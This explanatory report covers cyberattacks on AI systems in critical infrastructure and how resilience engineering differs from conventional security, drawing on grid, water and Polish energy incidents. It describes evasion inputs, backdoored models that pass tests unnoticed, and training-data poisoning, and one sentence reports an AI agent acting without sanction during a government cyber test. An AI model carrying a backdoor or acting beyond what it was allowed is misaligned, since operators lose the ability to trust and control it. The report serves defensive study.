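# Cyberattacks on AI systems in critical infrastructure, and how resilience differs from conventional IT security

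## What are critical AI-based systems, and what does conventional security protect?

Critical infrastructure consists of the systems whose failure would seriously harm public safety, health, security or the economy. Examples include power grids, water utilities, hospitals, transport networks and banks, and the United States recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024) traces some uses of artificial intelligence (AI) in critical infrastructure, such as scanning security logs for anomalies, back to the 1990s. Operators now also use AI to forecast demand, decide which equipment to repair first, sort alarms and suggest actions to staff. If a service depends on those outputs, an attack on the AI or a fault in it can disrupt the service.

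The harm an AI failure can cause depends on the service. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) contrasts a model failure at a bank, which might produce a needless fraud alert, with the failure of an AI-enabled control system at an electric or water utility, which might cut off power or water. The contrast somewhat understates the risk at banks, since a payment system can stop too, but much of this infrastructure does differ in that some of its computers control physical equipment.

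Engineers distinguish two kinds of technology. Information technology (IT) handles information such as email, bills, patient records and customer accounts. Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and devices that monitor or control physical processes and equipment, such as pumps, turbines and switches. It also includes fire control systems and electronic door locks. A crashed billing server delays bills, whereas a malfunctioning chlorine pump controller may make drinking water unsafe.

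### How operators build and use a model

In December 2025 nine security agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published joint guidance titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Following US law, it defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people have set. This definition is broad enough to include much conventional automation. An engineer writes the rules for a conventional controller, such as "stop the pump when the tank reaches four metres", whereas in machine learning a training procedure derives the rules from data.

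A toy example shows how. Suppose a utility wants to predict a town's electricity demand from the temperature, and its records show 80 megawatts (MW) at 0°C and 60 MW at 10°C. The model is a formula with one adjustable number, *k*:

demand = 80 − *k* × temperature

Training starts from a guess, such as *k* = 1. The formula gives 70 MW at 10°C, which is 10 MW too high. The procedure increases *k* slightly, measures the error again, and repeats until *k* reaches 2 and the error is zero. Real models take many more inputs and have anywhere from a handful to many billions of adjustable numbers, but most are trained in the same way, by measuring an error and adjusting the numbers to reduce it. The result is essentially a file of numbers. In a large model, no engineer can tell from that file why a given input produces a given output.

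After training, engineers test the model on records that they held back, then deploy it by connecting it to live data. In most systems, the numbers in the model's formula then stay fixed, and the model applies the same formula to each new temperature reading. Its predictions can become less accurate when conditions change. For example, if a data centre that draws 15 MW opens in the town, demand at 10°C rises to 75 MW, but the model still predicts 60 MW. CISA calls this loss of accuracy model drift, and it can happen without an attack. Engineers correct it by retraining the model on newer records, testing it again and redeploying it. Each time they repeat this cycle, they bring in new data and new software that somebody has to check.

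It is often unclear who is responsible for an AI system's security. An operator can buy a finished system, build its own, or pay a vendor to adapt one. CISA urges operators to decide in advance what the AI's manufacturer, the operational technology (OT) supplier and any contractor are each responsible for. Some OT devices now come with AI built in, and some of those need an internet connection to work.

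Three kinds of AI system matter here, and they differ in what they produce:

- **Predictive models** turn measurements into a number or a category. The demand formula is one. A hospital model that gives each patient a risk score is another.
- **Large language models** produce text in response to a prompt, after training on very large collections of text and often images. Developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can get different answers, and the answers can contain plausible falsehoods.
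- **AI agents** take actions through software tools as well as producing text or predictions. Many of them have a language model at their core.

A language model can become an agent when its permissions change, even if its weights stay the same. A model with last night's alarms in its prompt can draft a summary of them. If the same model is also given a login to the maintenance system, it can book a repair crew.

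### AI at each level of an industrial site

Industrial engineers commonly describe a site with the Purdue model, which sorts equipment into levels, from the devices that interact with the physical process up to the company's offices. CISA gives examples of AI at each level.

| Level | What operates there | An AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, and actuators such as valves and motors | Sensor readings supply the data for training predictive models |
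| 1: local controllers | Small rugged computers that each run one process, such as a pump | Some newer controllers run a small pre-trained model that flags abnormal readings on the spot |
| 2: local supervision | Screens and software through which staff oversee one process or production line | A model picks out early signs of equipment trouble and alerts the operator |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Systems that coordinate the site, and "historians", which store past measurements | A model estimates from stored data when a machine will need maintenance |
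| 4 and 5: business networks | Office IT | Language models and agents help with business processes, often on data exported from OT |

Most of the table's examples at levels 0 to 3 are predictive models, while those in the offices above are mostly language models. CISA describes its examples as a mixture of established and potential uses, so the table shows where AI can be used, including places where it may not be in use yet. In 2024, Crichton and colleagues found no explicit example in OT of generative AI, the kind that produces text or other content.

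That boundary has since begun to move. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2026) offers aLLarMa, a language-model tool that picks out critical alarms and lets control-room staff ask about alarms in plain English. Practitioners from California's grid operator, EPRI and a US national laboratory discussed their field experience with generative and agentic AI at a 2026 engineering conference in Montreal, according to *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, an article by OATI, the software vendor that convened the panel. Vendors are also adding AI to standard control-room products. *Artificial Intelligence in Energy Systems*, an analysis by Idaho National Laboratory (INL), covers AI features in several of these, including SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the software operators use to monitor and control a grid in real time.

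### Advice and control

Whether an AI system can change equipment or its settings matters more than the level at which the system runs. An advisory system produces a forecast, warning or recommendation, and a person decides what to do with it. CISA gives the example of a maintenance model that can read OT data but cannot write to any device, and whose recommendations go through the same approval process as any other proposed change. A controlling system adjusts equipment directly, for instance by altering the set point of a valve or the logic of a controller. CISA advises caution with controlling systems because a problem can escalate before operators know about it, and it wants limits on active control without a human in the loop. It also says that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT.

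Some industrial processes also need a response within a strict deadline, which an AI system may miss, especially when data have to travel to a remote data centre and back. In grid operations, Verdantix's *Market Insight*, a consultancy report, finds that AI adoption is accelerating in forecasting and planning but is still limited in real-time autonomous control.

The distinction between recommendations and commands is less clear in practice, because a recommendation that staff always accept is close to a command. CISA warns that operators who rely on AI may miss safety-critical information whenever the AI misses it, and may lose the skill of running the plant by hand. A service can therefore come to depend on an advisory system without anyone having decided that it should.

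### How widely operators use AI

The most reliable figure on AI adoption is for hospitals. ASTP (2025), the US government's office for health technology policy, reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI built into their electronic health records in 2024. The share is probably higher today because AI has advanced quickly since then.

Finance has a more recent survey, the fourth of British firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, published in October 2026 (Bank of England, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, 2026). *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) puts AI adoption at 86%. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report relaying the Financial Times, reports that 80% of respondents have deployed AI agents but only 2% grant them a high degree of autonomy. Only about 100 firms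 completed the whole questionnaire, and their answers were self-reported, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the gap between deployment and autonomy.

There is no comparable count for electricity and water. Crichton and colleagues judged in 2024 that it was hard to assess how deeply thousands of separate organisations used AI, and regulators are still trying to find out. New York's regulator launched an audit of AI at gas, water and electric utilities on 17 September 2026, according to *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026). The utilities may struggle to answer its questions. One expert told Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why.

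### A control-room assistant for the grid

*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) describes an AI assistant that helps power grid operators manage congestion, which means keeping the power on each transmission line within a safe limit. An overloaded line may have to disconnect, which shifts its power to neighbouring lines. Those lines may then overload too, and in the worst case the failures cascade into a blackout.

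Suppose two lines, each rated at 100 MW, feed a city, and the latest readings show 110 MW on the first and 60 MW on the second. The pair can carry the total, but the first line is over its limit. A dispatcher, who directs the flow of power from a control room, can often correct this without cutting anyone off. Switching connections at a substation changes the paths open to the current and might bring the flows to 90 and 80 MW. The dispatcher can also ask one power station to produce more and another less. The assistant's task is to find a good switching action quickly, which is hard because a real grid has so many lines and possible actions.

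It works in a five-minute rhythm:

1. Measurements of generation, demand and line flows arrive from the grid.
2. The assistant flags situations that seem to need action, ideally a few hours ahead.
3. For a problem the dispatcher chooses to tackle, it recommends an action, along with the predicted effect and a level of confidence.
4. The dispatcher accepts the recommendation, asks for more information, or looks for a different action, for instance by simulating the alternatives.

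The model that makes the recommendations is trained by reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error. The training procedure tries actions in a simulated grid, scores the results, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring actions more likely. Tjhay and colleagues then tested such a model in simulation by corrupting its inputs.

The assistant only advises the dispatcher. It cannot open or close a switch, and if it stops responding, the dispatcher still has the measurements and the simulation tools. It fits best at level 3 of the Purdue model, where CISA places systems that support operators' decisions.

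### What conventional security protects

Conventional IT security protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and the systems that hold it. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the information, integrity means that nobody has altered it without permission, and availability means that it is there when someone needs it. CISA distinguishes security in this sense from safety, a term it uses only for protecting people and property from physical harm.

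For the grid assistant, confidentiality covers the network diagrams, the measurements and the model file. The diagrams are more valuable to an attacker because they stay useful for years, while a voltage reading is soon out of date. However, CISA notes that a model can retain traces of the readings it was trained on, so even this short-lived data may persist in the model file. Integrity means that a flow of 110 MW reaches the assistant as 110 MW, and that the running model is the one the engineers tested. Availability means that the recommendation appears on the dispatcher's screen in time to be used.

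Security teams defend these properties with a cycle of routine work.

*Access control* limits who and what may connect. Staff log in with their own accounts, and each account gives access only to what its holder needs. Internal network boundaries stop someone with a stolen office password from reaching the substations directly. For AI, CISA recommends that the operational technology (OT) network push its data out to the model, so that the model needs no standing connection into OT that an intruder could use.

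*Monitoring* is the search for intruders who get past those barriers. Computers log connections and changes, and analysts or detection software search the logs for unusual activity, such as a 3 a.m. login from an unfamiliar machine. CISA also wants the assistant's inputs and outputs logged under a separate identity, so that investigators can tell its actions from a person's. When an alert proves real, the team isolates the affected machines and removes the intruder.

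*Patching* fixes software flaws that intruders could exploit. A vendor issues corrected software, and the operator installs it after trying it on a test system. This is slower in OT than in an office because an operator cannot restart a turbine's controller whenever an update appears, and much of the equipment is old.

*Backup* makes damage reversible. The operator keeps copies of data, settings and software from a time when everything worked, which CISA calls a known good state, and restores them after an attack or a fault. The team then uses what it learned from the incident to update access rules and monitoring.

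AI systems still need these conventional protections. The assistant runs on ordinary computers, and anyone who steals an administrator's password can replace its model as easily as any other file. CISA therefore tells operators to include AI in their existing security programmes. It also says they should be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual control.

Tjhay and colleagues assume this kind of protection is in place, with the assistant's model in secure IT systems, where staff can quickly restore or retrain it, and switching commands passing through OT with high security standards. They focus instead on the measurements fed to the assistant, which in real grids are often missing or wrong even without an attack.

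## How does resilience differ from preventing intrusion?

A broken sensor can lead the grid assistant to recommend a switching action that overloads a line, even though every computer involved is secure. An intruder can take over the assistant's server without cutting the city's power if the dispatcher, working by hand, keeps both lines below 100 MW. A utility judged by the security of its computers would do better in the first case, even though it did better at supplying electricity in the second.

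Engineers who work on cyber resilience judge a system by whether it maintains supply. *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (Ross, Pillitteri et al., 2021) defines cyber resilience as the ability to "anticipate, withstand, recover from, and adapt to" attacks, failures and other adverse conditions in systems that use computers. The guide, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as Special Publication 800-160, Volume 2, Revision 1, is voluntary for organisations outside the federal government.

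### An attacker who gets in and stays

The guide by Ross and colleagues assumes that defenders cannot always keep a sophisticated attacker out, or find and remove one quickly. Security specialists call this kind of attacker an advanced persistent threat. It has the skill and money to pursue one target for months or years, and it changes methods as the defenders respond. Large systems always contain some weakness it can use, such as an unpatched flaw or an employee who believes a false email. The attacker can also tamper with a product before the operator buys it, by altering a chip design or the tools that programmers use to build software. It may return even after a successful clean-up.

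This is a planning assumption, and many organisations will never face an attacker that capable. It is based on numerous reported breaches in which intruders went unnoticed for long periods, sometimes years. An engineer who accepts the assumption has to design for a system that an attacker partly controls.

Four goals follow from the definition. Anticipating means staying informed and prepared, with plans for attacks and for flaws discovered in suppliers' products. Withstanding means continuing the essential function despite trouble. Recovering means restoring that function during and after the trouble, often piece by piece. Adapting means changing the function, or the systems that support it, as threats and technology change.

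A system can withstand an attack that nobody has detected. Suppose an attacker falsifies a flow reading, and the assistant recommends an action that would put 115 MW on a line rated at 100 MW. A simple program could simulate each recommendation using readings from a separate set of sensors, and reject any that would load a line above its rating before it reaches the dispatcher. The check works the same way whether the cause was an attacker, a broken sensor or a badly trained model. It fails if the attacker can falsify both sets of readings, so its value depends on how separate the two sets are.

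Another technique in the guide, non-persistence, also works without detection. The operator reloads software from a protected copy at regular intervals, which removes malicious code. Each reload causes some downtime, which a continuous physical process may not be able to tolerate. Other techniques do depend on detection, such as moving work to a different machine when an alarm sounds.

Ross and colleagues break the goals down into eight objectives, which engineers can restate for a particular system and then measure. The right-hand column below shows how they apply to the grid assistant.

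| Objective | What it requires | Example for the grid assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent or avoid | Stop an attack from succeeding | Let only named engineers replace the model file |
| Prepare | Keep realistic plans for expected trouble | Rehearse a shift without the assistant |
| Continue | Keep the essential function going for as long as possible | Have dispatchers choose actions from their own simulations |
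| Constrain | Limit the damage | Give the assistant no means of opening a switch |
| Reconstitute | Restore as much of the function as possible, using parts that staff can trust | Test the restored model before reconnecting it |
| Understand | Know what depends on what, and what condition it is in | List every decision that relies on the assistant |
| Transform | Change working procedures | Require a second dispatcher to approve unusual actions |
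| Re-architect | Change the technical design | Add line sensors on a separate network |

The next table sets this approach beside conventional IT security.

| | Conventional IT security | Cyber resilience |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Information and the systems that hold it | The essential function, such as supplying power |
| Assumption about the attacker | Defenders can keep attackers out, or find and remove them | An attacker will get in, may stay hidden and may come back |
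| What counts as failure | Someone reads, alters or blocks information without permission | The service falls below the level people need, whatever the cause |
| Time horizon | From the attempted intrusion to the intruder's removal | From the system's design, through the attack, to its redesign |
| Typical measures | Access control, monitoring, patching, backup | Spare capacity, dissimilar components, separated networks, manual operation |

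The columns show differences in emphasis, and real security teams use measures from both. Restricted privileges and monitoring are also among the guide's 14 resilience techniques. "Zero trust" security, which checks each request even when it comes from inside the network, also expects intruders. But it aims to prevent unauthorised access to data and services, while resilience engineers also plan for the access they fail to prevent.

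### Robustness, reliability, fault tolerance and business continuity

Several older ideas overlap with resilience, and each leaves part of the problem unsolved.

Robustness is how well a model maintains its performance when something disturbs its inputs. The demand formula in the previous section, 80 − 2 × temperature, tolerates small errors. A thermometer that reads 1°C too high lowers the forecast by only 2 MW. But if the thermometer sends 60°C when the true temperature is 6°C, the formula gives −40 MW. A town's demand can't be negative, so the model has failed. The outcome then depends on whether the control room rejects the number and plans on yesterday's demand instead.

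*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by specialists from the aircraft, rail and car industries, makes the same distinction. Robustness widens the range of inputs the machine-learning component can handle, while resilience keeps the whole system working after inputs fall outside that range and the component fails. Resilience also has a limit, beyond which the whole system fails.

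Reliability is the ability to function under stated conditions for a stated time. Telecoms engineers aim for "five nines", or 99.999% availability, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (Farooq and Zhu, 2026) explains that such figures give assurance about normal operating conditions. Attackers, however, look for conditions outside the ones specified.

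A fault-tolerant system goes on working correctly when a piece of hardware or software fails. One common method is to have three computers calculate the same command and act on the majority's answer. The Space Shuttle's computers voted in this way on certain manoeuvres. Suppose each computer has a 1% chance of failing on a given day, and the failures are independent. The chance that two or more fail is

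3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%.

An attacker can make redundant computers fail together. If all three computers run the same software, and the attacker has a 1% chance of finding a usable flaw in it, the chance of losing all three is also 1%. The two extra computers add no protection against that attack. Engineers can make the three computers different from one another, but this is hard with machine learning. Delseny and colleagues note that engineers generally use machine learning for tasks where no other method performs as well, so a good alternative may not exist. Even with two different models, it is difficult to show that they will not fail on the same input.

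Defences against accidents can fail against an attacker. A checksum is a short number calculated from a file to detect accidental damage, but Ross and colleagues point out that an attacker can alter the file and recalculate the checksum to match. They recommend cryptographically signed checks, which an attacker cannot forge without the signing key.

Business continuity planning keeps an organisation working through fires, floods and power cuts, often from a second site with copies of the data. The same guide describes this as useful but insufficient, because an attacker, unlike a flood, may well choose the backup server as the best place to plant malicious code. A backup server with the same design as the main one is also vulnerable to the same malware.

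Researchers have worked on these gaps for decades. In the 1980s, specialists in fault tolerance began to treat an intrusion as a kind of fault, and called this field intrusion tolerance. One early design cut each file into encrypted fragments and copied them across several machines, so that an intruder who controlled one machine could neither read nor destroy the file. Research on survivability dealt with how a system can complete its mission despite attacks and accidents. The idea came from military engineering, and computer scientists applied it to networks in the 1990s. Ross and colleagues build on survivability and fault tolerance, but observe that survivability engineers usually plan for a disruption that people can detect and that eventually ends. A hidden intruder may cause no disruption for a year, and then cause one during a storm, when it looks like an accident.

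### Four assumptions that AI strains

Access control, patching, monitoring and backup each rest on an assumption about how attacks work. AI weakens all four assumptions.

Attackers can sometimes manipulate an AI system without unauthorised access, because some systems take in data from places that anyone can reach. Someone who warms an outdoor thermometer by 5°C lowers the demand forecast by 10 MW without logging in to anything. In *Towards Resilient Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of attacks on AI, Eigner, Eresheim and colleagues (2021) describe evasion as the most common attack on deep learning, the family of methods behind most modern AI. In evasion, an attacker feeds a deployed model an input designed to mislead it. The survey also cites experiments in which an adversary worsened a trained agent's performance just by acting in the same environment, with no direct control over the agent's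 inputs. Many of the other experiments it covers are less worrying for an operator, because they gave the attacker control of the entire input or knowledge of the model's internal numbers, and getting either would often take an intrusion in practice.

*Flaws in a trained model are harder to patch.* A programmer can often fix faulty code by rewriting one line, but correcting one error in a trained model can change its other outputs too. Suppose the demand formula gives 60 MW at 10°C and the right answer is 65 MW. Lowering *k* from 2 to 1.5 corrects the error, but it also moves the forecast at 5°C from 70 to 72.5 MW, even if 70 was correct. Retraining a large model can change millions of numbers at once, so engineers have to test the whole model again. Training on adversarial inputs can make a model more robust, but Eigner and colleagues regard vulnerability to such inputs as intrinsic to deep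 learning. Engineers can still patch the ordinary software around the model.

Security monitoring can miss a model with a backdoor, because the model runs on its usual server at its usual speed and gives normal answers until the attacker's chosen trigger appears. A high accuracy score is poor evidence that a model is clean, since a model with a backdoor can score just as well if none of 10,000 test records contains the trigger. Writing about military AI whose workings users cannot inspect, Eigner and colleagues call testing for backdoors "virtually impossible", which leaves armed forces to trust their vendors. That is too strong as a general rule, since researchers have methods that find some backdoors. Wrong answers are also weak evidence of an attack, because model drift can cause them.

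A utility may have no usable backup of an AI model after an attacker corrupts the training data. Suppose the corruption starts in January, the utility retrains its demand-forecasting model every month, and analysts discover the problem in July. If the utility keeps backups for 90 days, its oldest copy dates from April and is already corrupted. A copy saved in December would be clean but out of date. If a data centre drawing 15 MW opened in March, the December model's forecasts would be 15 MW too low, an error that retraining had fixed. The utility therefore has to rebuild the model from data it can trust, which takes longer than restoring a backup.

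These assumptions were already unreliable for ordinary software. The tampered chips and programming tools that Ross and colleagues describe defeat monitoring and patching even when no AI is involved, and NIST's *AI Research* page notes that some of the security risks of AI are identical to those of other software. AI adds new ways for the assumptions to fail, but an operator that has never tried restoring from its backups has a more basic problem to fix before addressing those specific to AI.

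### Is resilience a distinct goal?

A sceptic could say that resilience is good security under a new name. Keeping a service running sounds much like availability, one of the three classic security goals. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, widely used to manage security risks, already has six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. The technology news site SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that a draft NIST profile applies the same structure to AI. Security teams also no longer rely on prevention alone. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (Li and Zhu, 2025) describes how defence at the network's edge gave way in the 2000s to constant monitoring and incident response.

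Official definitions disagree on how resilience relates to security and prevention. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) says that security includes resilience. In a NIST guide, Ross and colleagues find that one of the agency's own broad definitions of security overlaps with cyber resilience but does not cover all of it. The European Court of Auditors makes prevention part of resilience, according to a glossary in Fraunhofer's *Cyber Resilience*. A Global Risk Institute report on banks treats resilience as the broader idea, and cites a 2011 paper for the contrary view by Bodeau and Graubart, who later co-wrote the NIST guide with Ross.

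Ross and colleagues acknowledge that many organisations say "cyber resilience" when they mean good security practice plus continuity planning. Their guide has a narrower subject. It covers how engineers should design a system to keep performing its essential function while an attacker is inside it.

An operator can achieve security or resilience without the other. Suppose the grid assistant's server stops for six hours and the dispatcher manages without it. The assistant's availability that day is 75%, while the city's supply is 100%. On another day the server runs without interruption, but someone has tampered with a sensor's surroundings, and the dispatcher accepts a resulting recommendation that cuts off a district. The assistant's availability is 100%, but thousands of people have no power. Integrity, in its usual sense, is also preserved, because the reading reached the assistant exactly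 as the sensor sent it. A security team that reports only on its computers would record the first day as a failure and the second as a success, even though the city lost power only on the second.

The Respond and Recover functions help, but they mostly concern what people do once they know about an incident. Whether the dispatcher can work without the assistant depends on design, staffing and training choices the utility made years before. Resilience is therefore a distinct goal, but a good security programme can include those choices. Resilience shares many of its tools with security and does not need a separate department.

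A more practical worry is that managers will use resilience as an excuse for weak prevention. A manager who hears that attackers will always get in may decide to spend less on keeping them out.

Resilience includes prevention. The guide by Ross and colleagues lists "prevent or avoid" as one of its eight objectives and assumes a foundation of ordinary security beneath everything else. Prevention also makes fallback more manageable. If a utility faces 20 attacks a year that would each force it to run by hand for six hours, its staff must run it by hand for 120 hours. If prevention stops 18 of those attacks, the total falls to 12 hours, which a practised team is much more likely to manage. Prevention also matters because some losses have no fallback. For example, no recovery plan can make network diagrams secret again once a thief has copied them.

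The worry is more convincing when it comes to budgets. Extensive redundancy raises costs and energy use, as Farooq and Zhu note, and money spent on a spare system is not available for patching. The patient, well-funded attacker in the guide is also more of a concern for a national grid operator than for a small water utility whose controllers still have their factory passwords. That utility would probably gain more from changing the passwords than from buying a second, dissimilar controller. Ross and colleagues allow for this by asking for resilience in proportion to how critical the system is.

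### When containing an attack stops the service

Security and resilience can require opposite actions during an attack. Shutting down the affected system is often the quickest way to contain an intruder, but it may harm the service more than the intruder has so far. Ross and colleagues point out that defenders themselves cause some disruptions when they remove components that they know or suspect an attacker has compromised.

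A water utility might find an intruder in the AI system that controls its pumps and need 24 hours to clean the system. The town uses 1 million litres an hour, and its storage tank holds 8 million. If the utility shuts the plant down, the intruder can do no more damage, but the tank is empty after 8 hours and the town has no water for the other 16. If staff instead disconnect only the AI system and run the pumps by hand at 70% of the normal rate, the tank loses 0.3 million litres an hour and lasts almost 27 hours, long enough for the clean-up.

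This compromise works only if the intruder has not also reached the pump controllers and the staff still know how to run the pumps. If the intruder is already in the controllers, the utility may have to choose between stopping the water and using machines it does not trust. Ross and colleagues accept that a system may have to run briefly in an insecure or even unsafe state, depending on how the people responsible rank their priorities. But the essential function is to supply safe water, so stopping the supply may be the more resilient choice if the intruder can change the chlorine dose.

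Restoring service quickly also conflicts with keeping attackers out, because it leaves less time to check that the restored system is clean, and an attacker can use the confusion of a recovery to get back in. Security analysts sometimes want to delay their response to learn what the attacker wants. Li and Zhu describe the choice between isolating a compromised computer immediately and watching it for longer in a controlled setting. Isolating it lowers the risk but may reveal to the attacker that the defenders know about the intrusion. Watching may be reasonable on an office network, but it is much harder to justify on a computer that can open a valve.

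The two goals also conflict when engineers design the system. A second AI model from a different supplier gives an operator a backup, but the operator must then trust another supplier and check another set of updates. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy and diversity together give attackers more points to attack, and that a more varied system is harder to monitor. They offer no general formula for the trade-off and leave it to the engineers of each system.

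An operator can make some of these decisions before an attack. The water utility can calculate how long the water in its tank will last, test how much its staff can pump by hand, and decide who has the authority to order a shutdown at night.

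## Who attacks these systems, and what has happened so far?

News reports use "AI attack" to mean several different things, and operators need a different defence against each. Some attackers use AI as a tool, as when a criminal has a language model write a program that might break into a pump controller at a water utility that uses no AI. Stronger passwords and faster patching help against this kind of attack.

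Other attackers target an AI system, for instance by falsifying the line readings that reach the grid assistant. Passwords alone may not stop this, so the operator also needs a way to check the assistant's recommendations.

AI systems also fail without an attacker. The demand model that kept predicting 60 MW after a data centre opened is one example. In another case, AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found unsanctioned behaviour by an AI agent during a routine cyber test.

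One incident can belong to more than one category. For example, an attacker could use a language model to work out which false readings will mislead the assistant. In the best-documented infrastructure cases of 2025 and 2026, the attackers either used AI as a tool or made little visible use of it.

### States, criminals and political groups

Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), traced three-quarters of a year's cyberattacks on British critical infrastructure to hostile states, according to Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months*. That share can only include attacks that somebody noticed and traced, and it does not measure how many did damage. Chatham House's *The UK must prioritize cybersecurity or be left dangerously exposed* (2025) names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as persistent and highly capable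 adversaries.

Some state attackers steal information and some destroy equipment. Others get into a network and wait, so they can disrupt it during a later crisis. Security specialists call this pre-positioning, and it is one reason resilience engineers plan for an attacker who is already inside.

Criminals mostly want money and often seek it through ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. Most do not care which sector they hit. CyberSmart's *6 key takeaways from the NCSC Annual Report 2025* (2025), a security vendor's summary, explains that they choose victims who are likely to pay, cannot tolerate downtime or hold sensitive data. A hospital meets all three criteria.

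A good fallback weakens the criminal's position. Suppose a shutdown costs a utility £1 million a day and recovery takes ten days. A £5 million ransom then looks cheap compared with a £10 million loss. If staff can run the plant by hand and cut the loss to £200,000 a day, the total loss is £2 million, and paying the ransom makes no financial sense.

Politically motivated groups want attention, and even a brief disruption of a small town's water supply can provide it. Some of these groups work for governments. CyberAv3ngers has posed as independent activists, but US agencies tie it to Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps. Starting in November 2023, the group compromised at least 75 industrial controllers, according to *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory by the FBI and six other US agencies.

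### The attack on Polish energy sites

On 29 December 2025, in cold, snowy weather, hackers attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms, a large heat and power plant and a manufacturing company in Poland. They demanded no ransom. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency response team, compares the attacks to arson.

Each farm connects to the grid through a substation that usually has no staff on site. A controller there reports to the regional grid company and carries out its commands. The attackers came in through internet-facing remote-access devices that required only a password. They then logged in to many of the controllers with default passwords. They installed corrupted firmware (the basic software stored on a device) on some controllers, which made them restart endlessly, and deleted the files on others.

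The grid companies lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska judges that the attackers had enough access to threaten generation too. Even the loss of all 30 farms would not have destabilised the national grid at the time. That was partly luck, since the same attack on a larger share of the country's generation could have destabilised the grid.

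Ordinary precautions limited the damage. Some of the computers that display a substation's condition did not use the usual administrator password. The attackers tried to crack the passwords on those machines, failed, and left them undamaged.

At the large plant, which heats the homes of nearly half a million customers, intruders had been active since at least March. They looked for computers with "scada" in their names and stole the database that held the organisation's passwords. In December, attackers deployed a wiper, a program that destroys data. CERT Polska could not confirm that they were the same people. The antivirus software did not detect the wiper, but a second security tool, which monitored a set of decoy files, detected changes to them and stopped the wiper on more than 100 machines where it had already started. The attackers tried a modified version the same day, which also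 failed. They also overwrote parts of some server disks directly.

The public learned of another attack only in August 2026, from CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026). It hit a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. The attack stopped a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system, which interrupted the joint production of heat and electricity. Staff reacted quickly, the outage was short, and customers kept their heating. The attackers came in through a private mobile network that should have kept the plant's equipment separate from the internet. A misconfiguration allowed any device on that network to contact any other. CERT Polska found the same configuration to be common in Poland and believes it is widespread abroad.

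Computer security failed at all these sites, but they did much better at maintaining services for customers because they had equipment that could run without remote commands and staff who knew what to do.

CERT Polska thinks a language model probably wrote one function of the wiper used against the manufacturing company, because the function is written in a different style from the rest of the program and contains nonsensical comments. It overwrites about two-thirds of each file, apparently to save time, but this is much slower than overwriting the whole file.

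Experts disagree about who was responsible. CERT Polska found that the attackers' infrastructure largely matched that of a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear, which analysts link to Russia's Federal Security Service. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security companies ESET and Dragos attributed the activity to a different group with moderate confidence. Attribution matters for diplomacy, but it doesn't change the need for wind farms to replace default passwords.

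### Attacks on industrial controllers

The FBI and its partner agencies report that a group affiliated with Iran has disrupted programmable logic controllers (PLCs) at US water and energy utilities and in local government since at least March 2026. PLCs are the local controllers at level 1 of the Purdue model. The agencies think the campaign escalated in response to hostilities between Iran and the United States and Israel.

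The attackers looked for controllers that anyone could reach from the internet and connected to them with the manufacturers' programming software. They copied the controllers' programs, then changed or deleted parts of them. They also altered the data on operators' screens.

At one victim, the attackers left the normal program running and added instructions that overrode its safety limits. Elsewhere in the advisory, the agencies describe changes that disabled alarms and emergency shutdowns. Such tampering is worse than a crash because operators may not notice it. For example, suppose a controller should stop filling a tank at four metres, but an attacker removes that limit and makes the screen show a steady three metres. The pump and screen keep working, and no alarm sounds until the tank overflows. An operator who has a separate gauge or walks over to look at the tank can still catch the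 problem.

The agencies report operational disruption and financial loss in "a few cases", without naming the victims. In July 2026 an attack with signs of Iranian involvement hit the operational technology of 30 community water systems in Minnesota, according to TechRadar. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* that hackers affected water pressure in some US towns and that officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. Low pressure can let contaminated groundwater into the pipes.

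Sabin also relays a report in *The Telegraph* that hackers backed by Iran shut down a British power plant for four days, without affecting the country's wider power supply. The evidence for this case is weaker. The type of plant and the devices the hackers reached are not public, and the one specialist who linked the shutdown to the US attacks did so with medium confidence.

The agencies mainly advise operators to take PLCs off the open internet. For Rockwell Automation controllers, they also tell operators to turn a physical switch to the "run" position, which blocks remote changes to the program and which an attacker cannot reverse remotely.

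### What AI has changed for attackers

One specialist told Sabin that attackers once had to buy a controller or study its manuals before they could interfere with it. AI shortens that work. In August 2026 the NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), another joint US advisory, warned that attackers were using AI to write scripts that target a widely used family of Siemens controllers. The scripts pose as ordinary monitoring tools and can read and change a controller's memory. They exploit known flaws and weak passwords.

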